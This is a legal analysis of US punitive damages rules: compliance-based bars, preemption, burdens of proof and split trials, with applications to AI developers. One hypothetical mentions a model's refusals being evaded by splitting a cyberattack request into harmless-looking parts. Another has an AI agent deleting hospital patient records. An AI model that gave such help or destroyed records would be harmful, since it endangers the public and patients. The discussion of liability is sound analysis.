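Colorado's *Section 13-64-302.5* (2020) protects a health professional from punitive damages for using a drug or product that a state or federal agency has approved, if the use is within the approved standards or is what a prudent professional would do. It also covers some uses outside the approval when they are clinically justified and the patient has agreed in writing. The section does not protect the manufacturer, and it has no exception for information withheld from the agency, which makes sense because the professional did not apply for the approval.

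### Statutes that cover almost any product

A few statutes protect companies outside medicine, and these matter most to AI developers. Much of their language also appears in the *Punitive Damages Standards Act*, a model state bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative legislators and businesses. ALEC approved the bill in 1995 and last amended it in 2014. Its separate *Drug Liability Act* closely resembles Oregon's drug rule.

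Arizona's *§ 12-689* is one of the statutes closest to the model. Tennessee has two general rules. Its *§ 29-28-104* (2024) covers products other than drugs and devices, and its *§ 29-39-104* (2019) includes a bar that applies in any civil action.

| Rule | What protects the company | Exception for withheld or false information |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Following the terms of an agency's approval, clearance or licence, or complying with all relevant state and federal rules | Intentional, and the agency itself must have found the violation by final action |
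| Ohio, products other than drugs and devices | Full compliance with all applicable government safety and performance standards | Fraudulent, proved by a preponderance of the evidence |
| Tennessee, products other than drugs and devices | Following the terms of an agency's approval or licence, or complying with a relevant statute or rule | In violation of regulations, and material to the approval |
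| Tennessee, any civil action | Substantial compliance with regulations that set specific standards and protect people like the plaintiff | None |
| ALEC model act | Following the terms of an agency's approval or licence, or complying with a relevant statute or rule | Intentional, but the agency need not have found it |

Arizona's bar is unusually strong because it covers products that an agency has cleared as well as those it has approved. Faegre Drinker's *510(k) Clearance Precludes Punitive Damages in Arizona* (2021) reported that courts had applied the bar twice within a month to devices like those in *Hrymoc*. Manufacturers benefit even more from the rule that concealment lifts the bar only if the agency itself has found it. In *Taylor v. Boston Scientific* (2020), a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a punitive claim at the pleading stage because the plaintiff alleged no facts suggesting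 that the FDA had found any concealment. As the defence blog Drug & Device Law observed, a plaintiff cannot prove the concealment independently at trial.

### Whether a jury may find that a company deceived a federal agency

The exceptions for withheld information may fail even when the company lied. In *Buckman Company v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that bone screws placed in their spines had injured them. The application for FDA clearance had described the screws as meant for arms and legs. The patients sued a consultant who had helped the manufacturer deal with the FDA, arguing that the agency would have refused clearance if it had known the intended use. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims, meaning it displaced the state law they relied on. The Court reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates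 is "inherently federal".

In *Buckman*, the patients sued over the alleged fraud on the agency itself. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages over a drug sues because the drug hurt her, and needs to prove fraud only to remove the company's protection. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this difference matters. According to *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer*, the Sixth Circuit held in *Garcia* (2004) that federal law preempted some applications of a Michigan statute with a fraud exception. The Second Circuit reached the opposite result on the same statute in *Desiano* (2006). The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed *Desiano* but divided equally, which left the disagreement unresolved.

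*Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals* concerned a man who died of a rare skin disease after taking Motrin. Texas law required his family to prove fraud on the FDA to recover for a failure to warn. Chief Judge Jones, writing for the Fifth Circuit, sided with *Garcia*. Her opinion, which Bexis (2012) quotes, rejected the distinction in *Desiano* because the Texas statute made recovery depend on "establishing" what amounted to fraud on the agency.

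Those cases concerned limits on ordinary liability, but courts have applied the same reasoning to punitive damages. Epstein Becker Green's *NJ Appellate Division Reverses Punitive Damages Award* reports that a New Jersey court found the state's exception preempted in litigation over the painkiller Vioxx. Hollingsworth LLP's *Federal Court Holds N.J. Statute Precludes Punitive Damages* reports that in 2018 a federal judge in Florida also found New Jersey's exception preempted, in a case about a Novartis cancer therapy.

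Bexis (2011) criticises *Desiano* for looking at the form of the claim and ignoring the substance of *Buckman*. He has a point, because in either kind of case jurors must decide what the FDA needed to know. But striking the exception while leaving the bar in place protects a manufacturer that obtained its approval by lying, which the legislature tried to prevent. Arizona largely avoids the conflict by leaving the finding to the agency, though plaintiffs must depend on officials who may never investigate. Oregon's exception for information hidden from doctors may also be safer, since the jury need not find that the FDA was deceived.

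*Buckman* could also apply to fraud on a future federal AI regulator. Yeary (2012) argues that its reasoning should cover fraud on any federal agency, and describes a court applying it outside the FDA context. *Buckman* helps a developer much less if the developer lied to a state agency, because the relationship between a state agency and a company it regulates is not inherently federal.

### Does any of this protect a frontier AI developer now?

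No U.S. agency approves general-purpose AI models before release the way the FDA approves drugs. Federal evaluators test some models by agreement with developers, but these tests do not approve or license the models. A developer therefore cannot yet rely on the part of these statutes that requires agency approval, except for products in fields that an agency already regulates.

Medicine is the main example. Suppose the FDA clears an AI tool that reads X-rays, and the tool misses a tumour. Arizona's bar could protect the manufacturer, but New Jersey's would not, because clearance alone does not qualify. Arizona also protects makers of component parts, so a developer that supplied the underlying model might claim the same protection. If the manufacturer had since replaced the model with a version outside the terms of the clearance, neither company should have a good claim to Arizona's protection.

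A developer without an approval could try to rely on its compliance with AI safety laws. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer approaches matters such as incorporating national standards and industry best practices. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety plans.

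Publishing a framework probably does not count as complying with a safety standard. One developer could promise to withhold any model that fails a dangerous-capability test, while another could promise only that executives will discuss the result. Both might satisfy the disclosure law, but their compliance would be little evidence of how safe either model was. Tennessee's bar on punitive damages, which applies in any civil action, requires "specific standards", and Ohio's requires a standard that covers the alleged defect. A general duty to describe one's own precautions does not fit either requirement well.

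California and New York have no general compliance bar like Arizona's, so a developer's compliance with their AI laws serves mainly as evidence there. Arizona's bar considers only Arizona and federal statutes and agencies, so a California filing would not count. Arizona also defines a product as an "object", which may exclude a chatbot that customers use over the internet. The bar covers services only if an agency regulates, approves or licenses them.

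A developer might argue that it complied with every relevant rule because there were none. Ohio's statute does not allow this argument because it requires an applicable standard. Arizona's statute is less explicit, but a court would probably reject the argument, since accepting it would give the strongest protection to the products the government had examined least.

Voluntary accords offer even weaker protection, because most of these statutes refer to legislation or to agency action under statutory authority, and a promise that companies make to the White House is neither. Arizona may be an exception, because it separately protects terms of service, representations and other practices that comply with an agency's "standards", without mentioning statutory authority. A developer whose disputed practice followed federal guidance could cite that clause, although a court might doubt that optional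 guidance was a standard. In other cases, keeping a voluntary promise is evidence of care, and knowingly breaking one can help the plaintiff.

### Bills that would give AI developers more protection

California's SB 813 came closest to giving AI developers a shield. Its first draft offered "civil immunity" for harm from a model or application that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. A later draft replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The immunity could have defeated a punitive claim outright, but the presumption would have mattered much less, because a plaintiff who proved malice would already have shown more than carelessness.

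Neither survived in the version that became law on September 9, 2026, which makes an audit under the new state-identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. According to CalMatters' text, the law does not require developers to undergo audits, and it states that the scheme is not an endorsement of any AI system. A developer sued in another state therefore could not present a clean audit as California's approval.

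The audits also became narrower. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysed an earlier version of the bill, in which audits covered compliance with state law or an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could show that staff report failed tests to executives as the company promised, without showing that the model is safe.

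Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in Congress in June 2025. It would give AI developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would publish technical information about the systems and their limits. The bill as introduced would not shield developers from liability for recklessness or willful misconduct, so it would block few punitive claims that could otherwise succeed. It would have a larger effect on claims for compensation based on ordinary negligence.

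Florida's SB 1616, from Senator Tom Leek, dealt with punitive damages more directly. It would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive awards only in specified circumstances. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, about seven months after the *Benavides* verdict against Tesla. Ifeng Tech's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $240 Million* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, notes that Leek could file it again in a later session.

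### Rewarding compliance without freezing the rules

Supporters of a bar think it unfair to punish a company for following the law. The American Tort Reform Association, a lobby group, argued in *Manufacturer Exemption from Punitive Damages* that courts should reserve punitive damages for unlawful conduct. A bar can also give companies a reason to seek approval and share their data. Without one, a jury might punish a company for a risk that expert regulators had examined and accepted.

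This argument is good when regulators have reviewed the actual product and the danger that caused the injury. It is much weaker when a company has met a general rule it knows is inadequate. Suppose a future regulation requires developers to test whether a model refuses direct requests for help with a cyberattack. A model passes, but the developer's staff then discover that users can get the help by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. If managers release the model anyway, a bar based on compliance could protect them from punishment for a danger they understood better than the regulator did.

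The risk is greater for AI than for most products because models change faster than agencies write rules. A company that can avoid punishment by meeting the old rule also has less reason to tell the regulator about the rule's weaknesses. Exceptions for withheld information don't solve this if they cover only information that the regulations already require companies to submit.

Legislators could keep much of the benefit by limiting the bar to dangers that an agency had specifically reviewed, and by requiring developers to report new evidence promptly. If the agency were federal, Congress would also need to state that juries may decide whether a developer had concealed that evidence. Otherwise, under *Buckman*, a developer could keep the protection even if it had concealed the evidence.

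## How sure the jury must be: clear and convincing evidence and Colorado's criminal standard

If no statute bars punitive damages, the jury must decide whether the plaintiff has proved serious misconduct. States differ on how sure the jurors must be.

### How the higher burden spread

Wisconsin raised its burden of proof for punitive damages in 1980, earlier than most states. Justice Shirley Abrahamson (1980) explained the change in *Wangen v. Ford Motor Co*. A 1967 Ford Mustang had stopped to turn left when another car hit it from behind and pushed it into oncoming traffic. Its fuel tank ruptured and caught fire, and two children died. The families claimed that Ford had known of the danger from tests as early as 1964 and knew how to correct it, but hid the danger to avoid the cost and bad publicity of a recall.

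Ford asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to rule out punitive damages in all product liability cases. The court refused, but it raised the plaintiff's burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence. Wisconsin courts had been applying the ordinary civil burden to punitive claims without discussing it. They already required clear and convincing evidence of fraud, undue influence and criminal acts alleged in civil suits, because such findings carry a stigma. Justice Abrahamson, writing for the court, reasoned that a finding of outrageous conduct carries a stigma too. She did not rely on Ford's warnings of economic disaster, which the available surveys did not support.

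Maine's highest court followed in *Tuttle v. Raymond* (1985). Ralph Raymond's car hit the one Hattie Tuttle was riding in, sheared it in half and seriously injured her. The court declined to abolish punitive damages, but it required clear and convincing proof of malice, meaning either ill will or deliberate conduct outrageous enough to imply it. Tuttle lost her punitive award because Raymond's driving did not meet this narrower conduct standard, so her case provides little evidence of the higher burden's effect.

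The Arizona Supreme Court adopted the same burden in *Linthicum v. Nationwide Life Insurance Co.* (1986), a dispute over a health insurer's refusal to pay for a cancer patient's treatment. Hawaii's Supreme Court did the same in *Masaki v. General Motors* (1989), a case brought after a van left a mechanic paralysed. It stressed that punitive damages are a form of punishment.

Many legislatures made the same change by statute in the late 1980s. Others acted later, including Arkansas in 2003 and West Virginia in 2015.

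### The rule in each state

| Burden for punitive damages | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 32 states: Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia, Wisconsin; also the District of Columbia |
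| Preponderance of the evidence | Generally in Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia, Wyoming |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Colorado |
| Unsettled or mixed | New York, South Dakota |
| No general punitive remedy | Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Washington |

Counts of the states that require clear and convincing evidence differ slightly because some states are hard to classify. South Dakota's statute, for example, requires that level of proof at a hearing before the punitive claim can go forward, which is different from requiring the jury to apply it at trial.

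New York's intermediate appeal courts disagree about the standard of proof for punitive damages. The First Department, which covers Manhattan and the Bronx, has required clear and convincing evidence. The Fourth Department, in the west of the state, accepted a preponderance of the evidence in asbestos litigation. New York's highest court has not resolved the conflict, so the standard can depend on where in the state the plaintiff sues.

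### Why the Constitution does not require it

In *Haslip*, the 1991 case about the Alabama insurance agent who pocketed premiums, the insurer argued that due process requires at least clear and convincing evidence. Alabama jurors had needed only to be "reasonably satisfied from the evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court saw considerable merit in a higher burden but held that the Constitution does not require one.

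The Court relied on Alabama's other protections. The trial judge had explained the purpose of punitive damages to the jurors, and he and the state's highest court had both reviewed the award. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *General Instructions Relating to Damages*, *Haslip* required only that jurors be told that punitive damages punish civil wrongdoing and that awarding them was optional.

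This reasoning works better for the size of an award than for the decision to punish. Suppose jurors wrongly conclude that managers knew of a defect and award $5 million. A judge can cut the award to $1 million, but the company has still been punished for something it did not do. Only a rule about proof reduces the chance of that mistake. Alabama's legislature had already adopted the clear and convincing evidence standard for later cases before the Supreme Court ruled.

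### What the burden covers

The higher burden usually applies only to proving the culpable conduct. In *Wangen*, it applied to whether Ford had acted maliciously or with reckless disregard. Jurors who are convinced of that may still award no punitive damages. If they do award them, they set the amount by weighing factors such as the gravity of the conduct, the harm it could have done and the defendant's ability to pay, and nobody has to prove that a particular figure is right.

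The plaintiff normally has to prove injury and causation only by the ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence. A juror might think it 70 percent likely that a heater caused a fire and 95 percent likely that the company's managers knew the heater was faulty. In most states she can vote for punitive damages despite her substantial doubt about the cause.

Some states apply the higher burden more broadly. California requires clear and convincing evidence both of malice and that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil actions* requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "the commission of a wrong" in circumstances of fraud, malice or willful and wanton conduct. A defendant could argue that causing the injury is part of the wrong, so causation must also be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The same section lets a plaintiff recover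 everything except exemplary damages by a preponderance of the evidence.

The burden of proof matters most when knowledge depends on several inferences. Suppose jurors think it 90 percent likely that a manager received a failed test result, 90 percent likely that he read it if he received it, and 90 percent likely that he understood it if he read it. The chance that he knew of the danger is then about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That easily meets the preponderance standard, but it is doubtful that it meets the clear and convincing standard. One email in which the manager discusses the result would make all three inferences unnecessary.

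### The burden before trial and on appeal

Judges must also consider the burden of proof when deciding whether a case should reach a jury. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), an organisation sued a magazine publisher for libel and needed clear and convincing proof that he had known his statements were false or had recklessly ignored the truth. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal judge considering summary judgment must ask whether reasonable jurors could find the evidence clear and convincing, but must leave disputes about witnesses' honesty to the jury.

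California's appeal courts have followed similar reasoning in punitive damages cases. A plaintiff can therefore lose before trial if the evidence could show only that the claim is more likely than not true. In Florida, by contrast, a judge deciding under *Perlmutter* whether a plaintiff may plead the claim ignores the trial burden.

In *Conservatorship of O.B.* (2020), the California Supreme Court settled how appeal courts should review a finding that required clear and convincing evidence. They must read the evidence in favour of the side that won, then ask whether a reasonable person could have found the disputed fact highly probable. The case concerned a young autistic woman whose relatives had obtained legal authority to make some decisions for her. The Supreme Court rejected the lower appeal court's view that the clear and convincing burden applied only to the trial judge.

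That test will apply to the malice finding in *K.G.M. v. Meta* if the appeals court reviews it. Meta and Google cannot ask the court to reassess which witnesses to believe, but they can argue that the evidence was too weak to make the companies' knowledge highly probable, even if the jurors believed all of the plaintiff's witnesses.

### Colorado's criminal burden

Colorado's statute adopting the criminal burden took effect on July 1, 1972, eight years before *Wangen*. The plaintiff must prove fraud, malice or willful and wanton conduct beyond a reasonable doubt. Willful and wanton conduct under § 13-21-102 is deliberate conduct that the defendant "must have realized as dangerous", done heedlessly and recklessly, without regard to the consequences or to other people's rights and safety.

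The leading case is the Colorado Supreme Court's *Qwest Services Corp. v. Blood* (2011). Andrew Blood was a lineman for the power company Xcel, which shared utility poles with the telephone company Qwest. In June 2004 he had to remove Xcel's equipment from a wooden Qwest pole that stood in a railroad's way. He checked the pole for rot by looking it over and striking it repeatedly with a heavy hammer, and he and other experienced linemen thought it was safe to climb. But the pole had rotted inside, below the ground, and crews had already taken down the cables and wire that helped hold it up. It broke as he was removing the last crossarm, and the fall left him paralysed from the waist down.

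Qwest had no record of inspecting the pole in 46 years and no programme of regular inspections for any of its roughly 157,000 poles in Colorado. In 1980 it hired a contractor to sample poles around Denver, then cancelled the contract three weeks later. A 1959 industry manual recommended inspecting a wooden pole after 24 years and every 12 years after that. Experts for both sides agreed that such inspections, which include drilling into the pole below ground, would have found the rot.

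The jury held Qwest entirely at fault. It awarded about $21 million for Blood's injuries, $750,000 for his wife's loss of companionship, and $18 million in exemplary damages.

### Why Blood could meet it

Qwest argued that the evidence could not prove willful and wanton conduct beyond a reasonable doubt. No Qwest pole had injured anyone before. Linemen tested poles before climbing them, and Qwest replaced any pole they reported as unsafe. Xcel had abandoned its own inspection programme in 1995. Qwest said it had neither known nor suspected that a trained climber would be hurt.

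The Colorado Supreme Court considered the question afresh, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict, and upheld the award. Much of the proof came from Qwest's own expert, who agreed that uninspected poles can rot, collapse and kill people, and that only regular inspections with drilling can detect rot below ground. A lineman's hammer test therefore could not replace them. The cancelled contract showed that Qwest had considered inspections and decided against them. The court held that a company can recognise such an obvious danger before anyone is hurt.

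Blood could meet the criminal burden because hardly anyone disputed the important facts. The reasonable-doubt standard helps a defendant much more when the case depends on an unreliable witness or an ambiguous memo than when the company's expert admits the danger and its files contain no record of inspections.

The court also made the plaintiff's task easier by accepting that Qwest "knew or should have known" that injury would probably result. That phrase is a poor fit for a punishment aimed at conscious wrongdoing, because a company that should have known of a danger may only have been careless, and Colorado does not allow exemplary damages for carelessness alone. The Colorado Judicial Branch lists a 1993 appeals court decision, *Miller v. Solaglas*, in which the court refused to use the phrase. The jurors in Blood's case had heard the statutory wording, "must have realized", which is closer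 to actual awareness. *Qwest* is still the higher authority, and it makes Colorado's rule easier for plaintiffs to meet than the burden of proof alone suggests.

Two justices dissented for a different reason. The trial judge had ordered the parties to leave out Qwest's conduct after the accident, although he later allowed some questions about it because of a contract dispute between Qwest and Xcel. In his closing argument, Blood's lawyer repeatedly told the jurors that Qwest still did not inspect its poles. The judge then told them aloud to consider only what Qwest had done before the accident, but the written instructions they took into the jury room did not include that limit. Justice Eid concluded that the jurors might have punished Qwest for its later conduct. Her objection is serious and makes the verdict weaker evidence that 46 years of neglect alone persuaded the jurors. But it does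 not affect the majority's conclusion that the neglect could have persuaded reasonable jurors.

Other Colorado plaintiffs have met the burden. In *Palmer v. A.H. Robins Co.* (1984), the state's supreme court upheld $6.2 million in exemplary damages for a woman injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, because the manufacturer had known of the risk and disregarded it. Plaintiffs do worse when the defendant's conduct has an innocent explanation. The Colorado Judicial Branch cites a case in which a company took other people's property over their protests, mistakenly believing it had a right to it. The appeals court held that this was not enough for exemplary damages.

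### Being certain that a company knew of a small danger

The burden of proof is easy to confuse with the size of the danger, because people describe both with percentages.

Suppose an AI developer's tests show that its agent has a 2 percent chance of deleting a hospital's patient records in the first year of use. The executive in charge replies, "I understand the 2 percent figure. Release it." The agent deletes the records and a patient dies. The developer's lawyer tells the jury that a 2 percent chance falls far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

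The lawyer has confused how likely the accident was with how sure the jury must be that the executive knew of the danger. The plaintiff must prove that knowledge, not that the accident was certain to happen, and the reply leaves no reasonable doubt that the executive knew. A second developer's agent might have a 90 percent chance of deleting the records, while jurors think it only 55 percent likely that any executive had seen the results. That agent would be far more dangerous than the first, but the evidence of knowledge would fail in every state that requires more than a preponderance.

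The executive's own doubts do not necessarily change this. Suppose she thought there was an even chance that the test was faulty and the agent harmless, but that if the test was sound, the chance of losing the records was 4 percent. She believed, overall, that there was a 2 percent chance of losing them (half of 4 percent). Jurors can be sure she accepted that risk even though she was unsure about the test. If she honestly believed the risk was 1 in 10,000, they cannot find that she knowingly accepted a 2 percent risk, even if experts later prove that the higher figure was right.

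Whether a known 2 percent risk is enough for punitive damages depends on the state's conduct standard. The plaintiff must prove the level of danger that standard requires, as well as the defendant's knowledge. Minnesota requires a high probability of injury, so the executive's email would be strong evidence against the claim. In Texas, the jury would weigh the 2 percent chance against the seriousness of the harm.

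Colorado is harder to predict. The statute requires conduct that the defendant must have realised was dangerous, and many people would call a 2 percent chance of a death dangerous. But *Qwest* refers to injury that would "probably" result. No single pole was likely to hurt anyone, but the court called an accident inevitable because Qwest had left so many uninspected for so long. A developer that sold the agent to 200 hospitals would be in a similar position, since the chance of at least one loss of records would be about 98 percent if the risks were independent. A developer that took a 2 percent risk once could argue that *Qwest* does not apply.

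### Should defendants get more of a criminal trial's protections?

The burden of proof should depend on how bad it is to punish a company that did nothing wrong, compared with sparing one that knowingly endangered people. If both mistakes are equally bad, jurors should punish whenever guilt is more likely than not. If wrongful punishment is three times as bad, they should be at least 75 percent sure, because the odds of guilt are then 3 to 1. If it is nine times as bad, they should be at least 90 percent sure.

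Those figures are close to judges' own estimates. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) surveyed federal judges, whose average answers were about 55 percent for a preponderance, 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Colorado's rule therefore makes sense if wrongly punishing a company is roughly nine times as bad as wrongly sparing one. That ratio is plausible for sending an innocent person to prison, but it is harder to accept when a company would lose money and its conduct could have killed many people.

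Redish and Mathews argued in *Why Punitive Damages Are Unconstitutional* (2004) that punitive damages give a private person the state's power to punish and let that person profit from using it. A prosecutor is not supposed to have a financial interest in a conviction. A higher burden of proof does not meet this objection, because the plaintiff still keeps the money.

In *How Should Punitive Damages Work?* (2009), Markel regarded punitive damages for retribution as a sanction between ordinary damages and criminal punishment. He therefore argued that defendants should have more protection than in an ordinary civil trial, including protection against repeated punishment for the same wrong, but less than in a criminal trial.

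Even Colorado gives defendants only some of the protections of a criminal trial. The Colorado Judicial Branch cites a case in which an arsonist had to pay punitive damages after a criminal court had already punished him for the same fire. Wisconsin lets the jury account for double punishment by considering earlier fines and awards when it sets the amount.

Texas has borrowed another criminal safeguard, the unanimous jury. Ten of twelve jurors can ordinarily decide a civil case there, but all twelve must agree on both liability for punitive damages and the amount. The divided jury in *K.G.M.* could not have awarded punitive damages under this rule.

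A unanimity requirement could matter more than the burden of proof. If each of twelve jurors independently had an 80 percent chance of being convinced, at least ten would be convinced in about 56 percent of trials, and all twelve in about 7 percent. Jurors deliberate and often change their minds, so the real difference is surely smaller. But in Texas a single determined juror can block an award, which gives the company a strong position in settlement talks.

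The U.S. Supreme Court has given defendants little reason to expect these protections as a constitutional right. In *Browning-Ferris*, the ban on excessive fines did not help the company because the government had neither brought the case nor stood to receive any of the money. Companies would gain nothing from the criminal protection against self-incrimination, because corporations do not have that right even when charged with a crime.

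Defenders of the civil approach also point out that prosecutors rarely bring these cases. Abrahamson, quoting an earlier Wisconsin decision, wrote that punitive damages reach hurtful conduct that almost always escapes public prosecution. Prosecutors also have search warrants and grand juries, while a private plaintiff depends on what the company hands over in discovery, so a plaintiff held to the criminal burden is in some ways worse off than the state would be.

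Clear and convincing evidence is the better compromise for corporate defendants because it gives them real protection against a mistaken finding about what their managers knew, without requiring private plaintiffs to investigate like prosecutors. The case for unanimity is stronger where awards are uncapped and can threaten a company's survival.

### Does the burden change verdicts?

There is little evidence that jurors decide differently under a higher burden. Kagehiro and Stanton tested this in *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985). Mock jurors read summaries of civil cases and applied one of the three burdens. Some received the usual legal definition, and others received a percentage (51, 71 or 91). Plaintiffs won less often as the percentage rose, but stricter legal definitions did not have that effect.

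Courts normally describe the standard to jurors in words rather than percentages, so the study's result casts doubt on the expectation that a new instruction will change verdicts. But reading a summary is very different from sitting through a trial, and the study did not specifically concern punitive damages. In a real case, a lawyer can spend much of the closing argument explaining what "highly probable" means and which facts fall short of it.

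Data from real trials do not settle the question either. The national award rates in Cohen and Harbacek's study combine states with different burdens. Comparing states would not isolate the burden's effect, because many states that raised the burden also capped awards, narrowed the conduct standard or split the trial.

A higher standard of proof can also reduce the number of punitive awards without lowering the success rate. Suppose 100 plaintiffs ask for punitive damages under the ordinary burden and 30 win. The state then adopts the clear and convincing standard, 40 plaintiffs with weak cases drop the request, and 20 of the remaining 60 win. A third fewer plaintiffs win, yet the success rate rises from 30 to 33 percent. A good study would have to count dropped and settled claims, but court records rarely show why plaintiffs dropped or settled them.

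The burden probably has its clearest effect on judges, who know how the standards differ and must apply the right one when they decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Under *Anderson* and *O.B.*, a plaintiff with a sympathetic jury can still lose if her evidence makes the managers' knowledge only likely.

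## Splitting the trial into phases

Jurors who learn early in a trial that a company is worth $200 billion may be more likely to find that it did something wrong. Many states therefore let a party demand bifurcation, which splits the trial into phases so that jurors do not hear certain evidence until they have decided the issues on which it might bias them.

### Two places to divide the trial

In California and Texas, jurors decide in the first phase whether the company owes compensation, how much, and whether its conduct was bad enough to punish. In the second phase, they decide only the punitive amount. In Ohio, jurors decide only compensation in the first phase and consider punishment in the second.

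| Rule | Decided in the first phase | Decided in the second phase | Who can demand the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| California § 3295(d) | Compensation; malice, oppression or fraud | Punitive amount | Any defendant |
| Texas § 41.009 | Compensation; liability for exemplary damages | Exemplary amount | Any defendant |
| Missouri § 510.263 | Compensation; liability for punitive damages | Punitive amount | Any party |
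| Arkansas Rule 42(b) | Compensation; liability for punitive damages | Punitive amount | Any party |
| Georgia § 51-12-5.1 | Compensation; whether to award punitive damages | Punitive amount | Nobody needs to, because the statute itself requires it |
| Tennessee, *Hodges v. S.C. Toof & Co.* (1992) | Compensation; liability for punitive damages | Punitive amount | The defendant |
| Ohio § 2315.21(B) | Compensation only | Whether to punish, and the amount | Any party |
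| Texas § 72.052, for commercial vehicle crashes | Compensation only | Whether to punish, and the amount | The defendant |

Mondaq's *Alternatives to Traditional Bifurcation* adds Mississippi and New Jersey to Ohio's group. In 2020, a committee version of a Missouri Senate bill would also have moved every punitive question to the second stage, but the enacted text, in Missouri Revised Statutes' *Bifurcated trial, when, procedure* (2020), keeps liability for punitive damages in the first stage.

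Ohio Revised Code's *Punitive or exemplary damages* excludes from the first phase only evidence that relates "solely" to punitive damages, so dividing the trial protects a company less than it seems to. Suppose a heater company's managers discussed a fire risk by email. If the plaintiff claims that the company negligently failed to warn her, she can use the email in the first phase because it helps prove that claim. If she claims only that the heater was defective, what the managers knew matters much less, and the company can ask the judge to keep the email out of the first phase. A company could also admit negligence, as Exxon did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and then argue that the email is relevant only to punishment.

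In federal court, the judge decides whether to split a trial. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 42(b) allows separate trials of particular issues for convenience, to avoid prejudice, or to save time and money. Ohio's civil rules give its judges similar discretion, which conflicted with the state's bifurcation statute. In Ohio, court rules override statutes on procedure but cannot change a substantive right. In *Havel v. Villa St. Joseph*, the Ohio Supreme Court (2012) held that the statute creates a substantive right to bifurcation, so trial judges must grant a motion to bifurcate.

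Under the reasoning of *Cohen v. Office Depot*, that label should not bind a federal judge, who should apply Rule 42(b) instead of Ohio's statute. Defendants may cite both to be safe, as the defendants did in one case before Magistrate Judge Litkovitz.

### A California trial from start to finish

Before a California trial begins, the defendant can ask the judge to keep evidence of its profits and financial condition out of the first phase, and the judge must grant the request. California judge Nellon (2025) gave the usual reason in *Tentative Ruling*, that a defendant's wealth might bias the jurors' view of whether it is liable.

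In the first phase, the jurors hear how the plaintiff was hurt, what her injuries cost her, and what the company's leaders knew. The standard instruction, *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (Judicial Council of California, 2023), tells them that the amount of any punitive damages "will be an issue decided later." If they award compensation and find malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, the trial continues. Otherwise it ends without the jurors hearing evidence of the company's wealth.

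Profits are harder to keep out than net worth, because a plaintiff may need them to prove motive. Suppose managers refused a $5 repair. The price of the repair helps show what they knew and chose, but the product's total profit is closer to the evidence that § 3295(d) postpones. A sensible judge would admit the repair price and make the plaintiff wait to use the total profit.

The second phase is usually short, as it was in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff presents the company's finances, the lawyers argue again, and the jurors set an amount.

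The plaintiff must present evidence of the defendant's finances in this phase. In *Adams v. Murakami* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a punitive award cannot survive an appeal unless the trial record contains meaningful evidence of the defendant's financial condition. An award should be large enough to deter without ruining the defendant, and a court cannot tell whether a $1 million award does that without knowing whether the defendant has $2 million or $2 billion. The court put the burden of supplying this evidence on the plaintiff because she is the one asking for the money. It also thought it unfair to make a defendant choose between revealing its wealth to the jury and losing the chance to challenge the award as excessive.

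This creates a practical problem, because the plaintiff ordinarily cannot investigate the defendant's finances before trial without a court order. Advocate's *Don't let phase two faze you*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, recommends planning early, since the defendant will almost certainly seek a protective order against requests for financial information. A plaintiff who cannot get permission to investigate before trial can still subpoena financial records and witnesses to be available at trial. She can also use the published accounts if the defendant is listed on a stock exchange, but a privately held company may not publish any. She could then win a finding of malice and still lose the punitive award for lack of an accountant's testimony.

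The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* lets a plaintiff seek evidence of a company's net worth before trial if she shows a substantial likelihood of winning exemplary damages. But if she asks for it, the court must presume that she has had enough time to investigate her exemplary damages claim, so the company can immediately seek summary judgment on the ground that she has no evidence for that claim. Any order she gets can authorise only the least burdensome way of finding out the company's net worth.

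### Why the same jury stays

California requires the plaintiff to present the financial evidence to the same jurors who found malice. Those jurors have spent days or weeks learning how the company behaved, and the amount of punitive damages depends largely on that behavior. With a new jury, the parties would have to present most of the evidence about the company's conduct again. The new jurors might also think the conduct less serious than the first jury did, and so set an amount that fits neither jury's view of the case.

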